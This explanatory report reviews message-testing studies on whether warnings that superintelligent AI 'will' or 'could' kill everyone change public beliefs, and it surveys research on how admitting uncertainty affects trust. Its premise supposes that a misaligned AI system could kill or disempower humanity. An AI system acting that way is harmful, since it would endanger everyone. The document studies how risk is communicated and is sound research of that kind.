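# Message tests of certain and hedged warnings about AI catastrophe

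## What are certain, hedged and conditional warnings, and how are they tested?

Some AI researchers and campaigners warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. Most of them mean superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms people at practically everything. They agree far less on whether to tell the public that such a system will kill everyone, that it might, or that it will if companies build it the way they build AI now. To help them choose, campaigners have turned to message tests, which are studies that show people one or more messages and measure their reactions.

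How to word these warnings concerned a small circle until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. He wrote that "AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios explained that people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders heard a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff.

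### Four wordings of one claim

| Wording | Does it name a condition? | How sure is it of the outcome? | Type of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligent AI will kill everyone" | No | Certain | Categorical |
| "Superintelligent AI will kill everyone if built with today's methods" | Yes | Certain, once the condition holds | Conditional |
| "Superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" | No | Uncertain, with a number | Probabilistic |
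| "Superintelligent AI could kill everyone" | No | Uncertain, in words | Hedged |

A categorical message states the outcome as certain. A hedged message marks uncertainty, either with words such as "could" and "might" or with a number. Hedged messages that give the chance as a number are called probabilistic. A conditional message states what follows if somebody does something. All four sentences are extinction messages because they are about AI ending humanity, however certain they sound.

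Certainty and conditionality are separate features, and a speaker can combine them in any way. *Book Review*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, accepts the claim that if superintelligence is built under present conditions, everyone dies, but adds "probably" before "dies", so its warning is both conditional and hedged. Another warning has two conditions, two hedges and a death toll short of extinction. Axios quoted Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as expecting humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if we build it "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims match those its makers intend.

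A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Write B for "someone builds superintelligence with today's methods" and D for "everyone dies". The overall chance of D is

P(D) = P(D | B) × P(B) + P(D | not B) × P(not B).

A person can be sure that building it with today's methods would kill everyone, so that P(D | B) is 1, and still think there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build it that way. If nothing else threatens extinction, that person's overall estimate is 10%. The person could then honestly say either "It will kill everyone if built with today's methods" or "There is a 10% chance that everyone dies." Public warnings often give a number without its condition, so listeners have to guess whether the 10% assumes that somebody builds it.

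### The book title and the 2023 statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a conditional warning that presents the consequence as certain if the condition is met. In the book's fuller version, if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They deny that this is hyperbole, but they also write that "the situation is not hopeless", since nobody has built the machine yet and people can still prevent it. An unconditional warning that "AI will kill everyone" would leave no room for that hope.

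On the book's website, under the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". They mean it the way someone would mean "You'll die!" when a friend lifts a vial of poison.

Informed readers disagree over how much the condition limits the claim. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, defends a narrow reading, on which someone who expects our understanding of AI to improve dramatically before superintelligence arrives can still accept the thesis. The reviewer in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (an abbreviation of the book's title) is sympathetic to the conditional claim but complains that the book repeatedly drops the condition. The reviewer argues that the unconditional claim needs a further premise, that either superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's or the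 differences will not matter. Since even specialists disagree about the condition, a survey respondent who reads the sentence once may miss it. A researcher studying conditional wording would have to check that respondents noticed the condition.

The other reference point is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it in 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It is worded as a recommendation about priorities, with no number, date or condition, and its only mark of uncertainty is the word "risk". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 95% can both sign it. People about that far apart did, including Yudkowsky and Soares as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.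 In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, hedged further by referring to "the risk that future AIs could pose a threat to human existence".

### The case for plain certainty and the case for hedging

MIRI (2024) makes the case for bluntness in its communications strategy. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes they will do so only once policymakers grasp that misaligned superhuman AI "will kill everyone, including their children". It argues that plenty of other organizations already offer a diluted message, while many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. It also argues that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them. Its main argument is that the measures it asks for are so large that "nothing but the full unvarnished message"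 will motivate them. MIRI accepts that it may lose credit and invitations in the short term.

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, gives some supporting experience. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they lacked time. Soares thinks speakers do real damage when they believe the danger is substantial but still say it deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". His advice is about what to say, though, and he concedes in a footnote that listeners who perceive arrogance or overconfidence can turn against the speaker.

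The main argument for hedging is that overconfident warnings provoke a backlash. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warns of grave dangers but also tells people to avoid "doomerism", which includes the belief that doom is inevitable. He calls that belief false and self-fulfilling. He argues that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable. He writes of his own warnings, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." A commenter under *The title is reasonable* makes the more tactical argument that many readers will "bounce off" such a confident claim of doom, whereas a risk above 20% is much easier to defend and already supports many of the same conclusions.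 The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei attacks anyone who speaks too plainly.

Surveys can't settle the part of this dispute about whether the categorical claim is true. The rest consists of predictions about how audiences will respond, which researchers can test.

### What tends to change along with certainty

A clean test would change only how certain a warning sounds. This is difficult because a message written to sound more certain usually differs in other ways too.

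Certain and hedged warnings may also differ in severity. "Everyone dies" describes a worse outcome than Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", so a listener who prefers one warning could be reacting to its severity or its probability. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research group Rethink Priorities raises the possibility that making a message more severe makes it less plausible.

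Hedged warnings may differ from certain ones in subject as well as certainty. Soares recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests' boldest warning was that future AIs could perhaps help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied with a bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity. If a survey compared the guests' warning with "AI will kill everyone", nobody could tell whether a difference in responses came from the word "perhaps" or from the change of subject to Iran.

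Emotion also complicates the comparison, because how frightening a warning is doesn't depend only on how certain it is. One sentence Soares recommends, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", is frightening even though it is strictly hedged, while a technical report can state a certainty without alarming anyone. The speaker matters too. Hubinger's 10% came from a senior employee of an AI company weeks before its stock-market launch, and commentators took it for a blunder or for marketing by fear. They would not have suspected either if a retired professor had given the same figure.

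A search up to December 2026 found no experiment on AI warnings that varied certainty alone, so interpreting each study requires checking what differed between its messages.

### Five kinds of study

An opinion poll with a well-drawn sample measures how common an opinion is in a population. In polling by Rethink Priorities, for example, 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites 70% agreement with the same sentence among 1,001 US voters in July 2023 and about 40% among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. These polls can't measure how a warning affects people, because everyone polled read the same one. They also can't show whether people were responding to the mention of extinction, the comparison with nuclear war or the call for priority.

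A pre-post study questions the same people before and after a message, often without a comparison group. Kestin and Soares ran one at Harvard in March 2026, at an event with a 13-minute talk by Soares on the book, a moderated conversation of about 35 minutes that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%; 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The reason for the shift is unclear. The attendees had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title, and they may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker hoped for. The study also did not vary the certainty of the message or include a second group that heard something else, so it cannot show whether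 the certainty, the arguments or the speaker's manner changed people's estimates.

A survey experiment randomly assigns a message to each respondent. This spreads worried, skeptical and inattentive people about evenly across the groups, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce comes from the message. If about half of each group supports a policy, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to 4 percentage points between two groups of 1,000, and up to 14 points between two groups of 100. The experiment measures the effect of the whole message, so if two messages differ in both certainty and subject, it can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also measures the effect of only a single exposure, usually minutes later, on respondents who have to look at the message.

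In MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling), people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages, and analysts turn the picks into a ranking. The method works well for long lists of slogans, since choosing a best and a worst is easier than scoring thirty lines from one to ten. The ranking is relative, so the top message in a weak field may persuade nobody. Respondents are also judging how compelling a message sounds, and a message can sound compelling without changing their minds.

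A dial test is a focus group whose members turn a dial to show their approval moment by moment as they watch a speech or an advertisement. It can identify the phrase at which approval drops, and the moderator can ask why in the discussion afterwards. However, the groups are small and rarely representative. Falling approval is also hard to interpret when the message is a warning, because people can dislike hearing that they may die and still believe it.

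### What the studies measure

Concern is how worried people say they are, and estimated probability is the chance they give the outcome. That estimate depends heavily on what the question tells them to assume. Kestin and Soares asked for the probability on the assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", and they grant that this wording may have raised the answers. They also asked how confident people were in their own estimates, which is a separate measure because someone can be very sure that the risk is 10%.

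Credibility covers whether people believe the message and whether they trust the speaker. A warning could raise listeners' estimate of the danger while lowering their trust in the speaker. Policy support is the share of respondents who favor a stated measure, such as safety testing or a pause in development. Salience is how important people think the issue is compared with others. It can stay low while policy support is high, because people can support safety testing in a survey without giving anything up.

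Intention is what people say they will do, such as writing to a representative or voting on the issue, and action is what they actually do afterward. Most surveys measure intention but not action, though some include a petition or a chance to donate part of the participation fee and count how many people sign or donate.

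## What happens when people are given a probability of extinction, or told that everyone will die?

A few studies come close to testing this. Participants estimated how likely an AI catastrophe was, saw a warning, and then estimated again. One warning included a figure of about 5%. Another was a public talk whose speaker argued that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence.

### Short arguments, small shifts

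AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, polled about 570 Americans in 2024 for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The main round included 500 of them. Respondents first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, "causes humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

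Ten of the arguments appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours will dominate us. Another is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. The eleventh was a control. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

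In the main round, 65% of the 500 people gave the same estimate both times, 20% (roughly 100) raised it and 15% (75) lowered it. The average for the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3%, which apparently means percentage points. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time, so the main round is only weak evidence that short arguments raise estimates.

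The music text ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for compellingness. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But respondents may have rated the text highly because it is believable that AI will change how people make music, and nobody asked whether the argument was compelling as a reason to expect extinction. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to changes in belief. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and one participant gave an argument a 4 while cutting their own estimate from 26% to zero.

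The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave substantially lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who worked on the polls, suggested that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look acceptable.

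In the first, small round, each argument came with a few counterarguments. Below the argument about dominance, for example, AI Impacts pointed out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. Of the 40 people whose estimates were compared, 21 lowered them, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 80 tries. Estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, after AI Impacts had removed the counterarguments. This is decent evidence that the counterarguments caused the drop, but AI Impacts compared separate rounds of polling and did not randomly assign people to see them.

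This result is about counterarguments, which give the listener a reason to disagree, rather than hedging, which admits that the speaker is unsure. Somebody can hedge by writing "AI could kill everyone" without mentioning elephants or beetles.

The ten real arguments differ in how certain they sound, and the more certain ones did not raise estimates most. The three that did were about human processes getting out of hand: people with too much power, dangerous tools, and events moving too fast for anyone to control. The argument about powerful people uses "may" in every step: people given much more power may choose futures others would consider catastrophic, AI may give some of them that power, and the result may be a catastrophe. The argument about dominance concludes without hedging that AI will dominate humans, and it ranked in the next group down. But these arguments have different subjects,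 and only about 45 people read each one. At the average rates, nine of those 45 would raise their estimates and seven would lower them, so two or three people could reorder the whole list.

### How a stated 5% could lower an estimate

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all eleven, behind even the text about music. AI Impacts found this interesting because campaigners cite experts constantly. In the published version of the argument, typical members of the relevant expert groups put "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" on extinction or a similar loss of power. Readers who discussed the polls quoted the figure as 5%, without the range.

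One of those readers offered an explanation: most respondents learned from this argument that the experts were less worried than they themselves were. Across the poll, respondents' own estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

Psychologists call it anchoring when people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Suppose each reader shifts their first estimate a fifth of the way toward 5%.

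| First estimate | Second estimate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
| 11% | 9.8% | −1.2 |
| 24% | 20.2% | −3.8 |
| 50% | 41% | −9 |

More generally, if people move a share *w* of the distance from their own estimate to the experts' figure of 5%, a group with a mean of 24% will change its average by *w* × (5 − 24), or −19*w* points. Suppose the rest of the argument would have raised the average by 1.3 points, like a typical argument in the poll. The warning would then have no net effect on the average if *w* were 1.3/19, or about 7%.

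The anchoring explanation fits, but nobody has tested it, and there are at least two others. People may have learned from the number, since someone who trusts experts has a good reason to abandon an estimate of 24% after finding out that experts say 5%. Anchoring in the strict sense happens even when the number carries no information. The argument may also have ranked last by chance, because few people read each one.

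A first check would be to compare readers of the expert argument by their starting estimates. If seeing the 5% figure moved readers towards it, those who began below 5% should have gone up and those who began above it should have come down, both more than among readers of the other ten texts. The comparison is needed because people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever they read in between. A proper experiment would randomly assign people to read the same paragraph with 5%, 30% or no number. Telling some of those shown a number that it came from experts, and others that a computer drew it at random, would separate learning from anchoring. Testing the effect of how certain the wording is would require more groups.

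A small pilot suggests that the damage from quoting a probability depends on what the researcher asks afterward. For *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four texts, 25 people to each. Twenty of them were friends and family. One text reported experts' concern, including a survey in which most AI researchers put the chance of extinction or another catastrophic outcome at 5% or more. The AI Impacts argument used about the same number, yet this text raised concern by an average of 1.52 points, the second most of the four. A story about gradually losing control of AI came first with 1.88. Wilson asked only whether the reading had changed people's concern and never asked for a probability, so respondents had no earlier estimate for the 5% to lower.

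The pilot is weak evidence. The differences among the four texts could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for support for regulation). Wilson reports that 79% of readers became more concerned and 81% more supportive of federal regulation, but the pilot had no control text, and readers rated their own change on a scale with three options for "more" and only one for "less".

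People's estimates of such low probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, with 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, researchers gave members of the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The examples probably anchored these answers, so the second set is no more trustworthy than the first. Such a large gap suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind, so a campaigner who gives people a number may be influencing the scale they use more than changing what they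 believe.

The average estimate that AI Impacts collected before respondents read anything was above 20%. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% might therefore reassure a respondent who had just entered 24%, rather than alarm them.

### An hour on the case that everyone dies

In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard, followed by a conversation with Harvard physicist Greg Kestin. The audience heard a much longer and much more confident message. Their mean estimate of the danger rose by only about 6 percentage points, but the median rose from 50% to 70%.

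The gap between those two results comes from the answer options. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges and counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterward, so the median could only jump by 20 points or stay the same. The share of people who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%, which gives a better sense of the size of the change.

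Newcomers moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to their familiarity with the subject. Afterward, the less familiar groups gave higher estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. But the fall among experts comes from only two people. The rest of the pattern is also uncertain, because the organizers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, and attendees surprised by the talk may have been more inclined to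 say they had known little beforehand.

People also became more confident in their answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most among newcomers, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too. Kestin and Soares took this as a sign that attendees had really updated their beliefs. But one would equally expect this after an hour with a confident, articulate speaker, whether or not the speaker was right.

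Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority started at 93%, which left little room to grow, and rose to 96%. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. This audience was unusually worried. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which the organizers adapted their probability question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

Soares co-wrote the paper reporting the results, so he was assessing the effect of his own talk. Readers can use the paper's numbers to allow for that, but not for the lack of a comparison group.

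The event is evidence against the fear that bluntness drives people away. A confident case for near-certain doom did not turn this audience against the idea, even though Kestin raised objections throughout the conversation. In the first AI Impacts round, written objections seem to have turned the effect negative. The obvious difference is that Soares could reply to Kestin's objections, while the written ones went unanswered, but the two audiences also had little in common. The attendees did not simply adopt Soares's certainty, as about a third still put the risk below 40% afterward.

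### Articles, videos and a packet of warnings

Campaigners had run before-and-after tests of this kind since late 2022. *Paper Summary* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2023) reported on 500 Americans and Dutch people who each read or watched one media item. The items included a CNN video headlined "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race", an Elon Musk video billed as a last warning, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

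The Existential Risk Observatory also asked people to list the events most likely to end humanity. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of its audience added AI to the list or moved it up, with an average of 40%. The group counted anyone who moved AI down as showing no effect, so these percentages cannot show a backlash.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a second round, in April 2023, that bears more directly on the dispute over certainty. It tested seven items, each on 50 Americans. Two were Time magazine articles, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate of the probability of extinction by 11 points, the most of any item, and the other raised it by about 4, which tied for the least. This could be read as evidence that certainty is more persuasive, since both articles appeared in the same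 magazine and Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of the view that doom is nearly certain.

Concern, however, rose by the same 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after each of the Time articles. The biggest increases, of 1.5 points, came from The Economist and CNN. If blunt certainty made Yudkowsky's article effective, it raised people's probability estimates without making them any more worried than the other Time article did. The 7-point gap in those estimates, between two groups of 50, may also be mostly noise. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for estimates that can run from 0 to 100, the standard error of the gap would be 4 points. The articles also differed in author, argument and much else.

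A hedged message also succeeded in the same data. The Hawking video from the first round, whose headline contained the word "could", did so well that the Existential Risk Observatory called it an exception to its finding that longer videos work better. Stephen Hawking's fame is at least as good an explanation as the headline.

None of these rounds had a control group. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides better evidence that warnings about doom have an effect. In its randomized experiments, headlines with such warnings raised concern about catastrophic risks.

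It is less clear which beliefs a warning changes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", so the excerpts were at least partly hedged. Afterwards, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence for both changes was strong. The researchers calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions of AI's social impact had changed than if they had not, and 37 times more likely for confidence in safety testing.

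The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to extinction, that humans might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading, which would make a change harder to detect. The drop in confidence about testing should interest campaigners for mandatory safety tests. Some readers who lose faith in testing may want a pause instead, and others may conclude that no regulation will help, but the researchers did not ask about this.

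### An estimate of 5% and a threshold of 30%

Raising people's estimates of extinction risk helps campaigners only if higher estimates change what people want or do. For *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, asking about extinction in general rather than from AI specifically. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would need to be around 30% before prevention became society's highest priority. Respondents wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several.

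These two numbers seem to favor blunt warnings. If a listener with the median views hears Hubinger's figure and accepts it completely, their estimate doubles to 10%, still only a third of the way to the threshold. If the listener instead believes a speaker who says that everyone will die, their estimate easily exceeds the threshold, and it does so even if they discount the claim by half.

That inference assumes people act on their thresholds, and there is reason to doubt it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely and did not name AI. "Likely" ought to mean more than 30%, which would put everyone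 who chose it past the threshold, yet more than nine in ten of them did not rank AI among their top two issues.

People who call extinction "likely" may not mean it very seriously, may see nothing a politician could do about it, or may feel that rent and medical bills can't wait. If any of these explanations is right, a more certain warning that moved people from "possible" to "likely" would leave the main obstacle in place. Arguments may not remove it either, since Coleman and colleagues found it hard to change people's views on the relative importance of preventing extinction by giving them reasons.

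### Why the results cannot rank certain against hedged warnings

It is easy to line up the three main before-and-after results and look for a winner.

| Source | Who answered | What they read or heard | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans | One short argument | 24% | About 25% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch people | One article or video | 13.5% | 20.3% |
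| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | About an hour of talk and discussion | 50.5% | 56.9% |

The table shows about 6 points for Soares's near-certainty and about 1 for the milder arguments in the AI Impacts poll, but the gap may not be due to the message. The Harvard audience listened for an hour, while the poll's respondents read a few lines. The Harvard audience had also gone out on a weekday evening to hear about human extinction, while respondents in the other two studies were answering surveys.

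The three questions concerned different probabilities. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and AI Impacts told them to assume that humanity develops very advanced AI. The Existential Risk Observatory set no such condition, and it asked only about extinction, while the other two also included a severe loss of human power. Somebody might think that there is a 40% chance that companies will proceed unimpeded, that AI would destroy humanity with a probability of 50% if they do, and that the danger is otherwise negligible. This person would answer 50% to Kestin and Soares and 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% to the Existential Risk Observatory.

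The size of a shift also depends on how one measures it. The Harvard talk raised the average estimate by 6.4 percentage points and the media items raised it by 6.8, which is about the same. Measured in odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, the media items raised the average estimate by a factor of about 1.6 and the talk by about 1.3. The two measures differ because odds take the starting estimate into account. Going from 1% to 7% is a far larger change in belief than going from 50% to 56%, although both are shifts of 6 percentage points.

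All these problems would be smaller if researchers had given similar people two versions of one warning. Hou and colleagues ran a similar test on another feature of language. In their main experiment, they rewrote published articles about AI into two versions with the same substance, one describing the systems in human terms and the other not. They randomly assigned 718 people to read one or the other and found little or no difference in the opinions they measured. Nobody has published an equivalent test of "will" and "could". The result might differ, because describing a program as "thinking" is largely a matter of style, whereas changing "could kill everyone" to "will kill everyone" changes the claim.

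## Does admitting uncertainty cost a warning its credibility?

Researchers have tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in claims about unemployment figures, climate change and COVID-19, but such tests are missing for AI. They give some people a claim on its own and others the same claim with a statement of how uncertain it is, then ask both groups how much they trust the claim and the people behind it. Most of these experiments found little or no loss of trust, though some ways of admitting uncertainty reduced trust more than others.

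### Ranges and vague disclaimers

The best-known experiments appear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In the first, 1,122 people read about the number of unemployed people in Britain, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. One group saw only the figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, which in the unemployment example was 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure and the sentence "there is some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower".

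| What people read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and the vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust, while the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point. Three more online experiments brought the total to 4,249 people, and van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four using Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. For the vague sentence, *d* was −0.55 for trust in the number, so the average person who read it trusted the number less than about 71% of those who saw the figure alone did. For trust in the source, it was only −0.21. For the range, *d* was −0.15 for the number and −0.03 for the source, the latter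 indistinguishable from zero.

Saying that the figure could be "a lot" higher or lower did not damage trust detectably more than saying "somewhat". Single words such as "estimated" and "around" did not reduce trust, apparently because readers did not notice that they signaled uncertainty. In a field test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% on its own, with the word "estimated", or with both that word and a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist was about the same in all three groups.

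The largest replication is by Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In spring 2020 they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and a vague disclaimer lowered it by 0.26. Only the disclaimer significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12 points, and most surveys would not detect effects this small.

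AI warnings are forecasts, so a second study by Kerr and colleagues is more relevant. They gave 2,309 British people either an estimate of the past week's average daily COVID deaths (555) or a forecast for the coming week (591). Giving a wide range around the forecast (371 to 1,081) did not significantly lower trust in the number or the source. The vague disclaimer again lowered trust in the number, for both the estimate and the forecast.

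Dario Amodei's remark that nothing in his essay is "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood" resembles the vague disclaimer more than the range. A plain "could" may reduce credibility less. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which words such as "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible.

### Best cases, worst cases and storms

Admitting uncertainty raised trust in one experiment. Lauren Howe and colleagues told 1,174 American adults that scientists expected the sea to rise about 4 feet over the next century. Some read only this estimate, while others also read a worst case of 7 feet, or both that worst case and a best case of 1 foot. High trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points more common among people who saw both cases than among those who saw only the estimate (De Witte, 2019, *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in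 scientific predictions can help and harm credibility*). Howe also reports, in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, that people who saw both cases considered sea level rise a more serious problem.

Half of the respondents then read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. Among people who had seen both the best and the worst case, this erased the gain, and high trust was 4.9 points lower than for the bare estimate. Only about 200 people can have read each of the six versions, so both figures are imprecise. It is safer to conclude that the gain disappeared than that trust fell below its level with no admission of uncertainty.

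Giesbrecht reports in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the storm passage, besides admitting uncertainty, described oceans surging as high as 20 feet and suddenly flooding cities. Readers may have reacted to this more frightening picture, or to the extra length, rather than to the word "unpredictable".

### A range, a disagreement or ignorance

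Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, tried to explain why experiments like these produce different results. They sorted 68 experiments, with nearly 39,000 participants, by the type of uncertainty in the message. Two of their four types, known gaps in knowledge and the chance that later discoveries will overturn a finding, are both forms of ignorance.

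| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Effects in the review |
|---|---|---|
| A range or probability | "7–15 cm" or "a 65% chance" | Positive or none |
| Disagreement | Half of the experts see a link and half deny it | Often negative, never positive |
| Ignorance | "Much remains unknown" | Mixed |

The pattern is less consistent than it looks. Gustafson and Rice counted statistically significant results without averaging their sizes, and their list includes a 1995 study in which ranges made a source seem more trustworthy but less expert. The result also depends on how they classified the messages. They classed van der Bles's vague sentence as ignorance, but *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) gives nearly the same sentence as an example of the type that includes ranges. If Gustafson and Rice had classed it that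 way, their first row would have contained clear negative effects.

When Guo and colleagues averaged effect sizes across 43 articles, the differences shrank. Admitting ignorance slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while giving a range or reporting disagreement had no detectable effect. Reporting disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favorable (*d* = −0.12), and so did giving a range, though the result for ranges rests on three studies. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found no overall effect on trust in the source.

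Averages across different topics and messages can hide a real difference between the three kinds of uncertainty, so an experiment that compares them directly is more informative. Gustafson and Rice (2019) ran such an experiment with 2,247 Americans in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*. Only disagreement did significant harm, and only for climate change, not for genetically modified food labeling or machinery hazards.

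AI extinction estimates most closely match disagreement, caused by ignorance, because the public hears them from rival experts. One informed person says 10%, and others say 2% or 95%. "A 10% chance" looks like the first kind of uncertainty because it has the same form as "a 65% chance", but it is one person's judgment about something that nobody understands well. A range around an unemployment figure is calculated from a sample using a known method. Even the "0.4% to 5%" in AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion was a spread of views rather than a margin of error.

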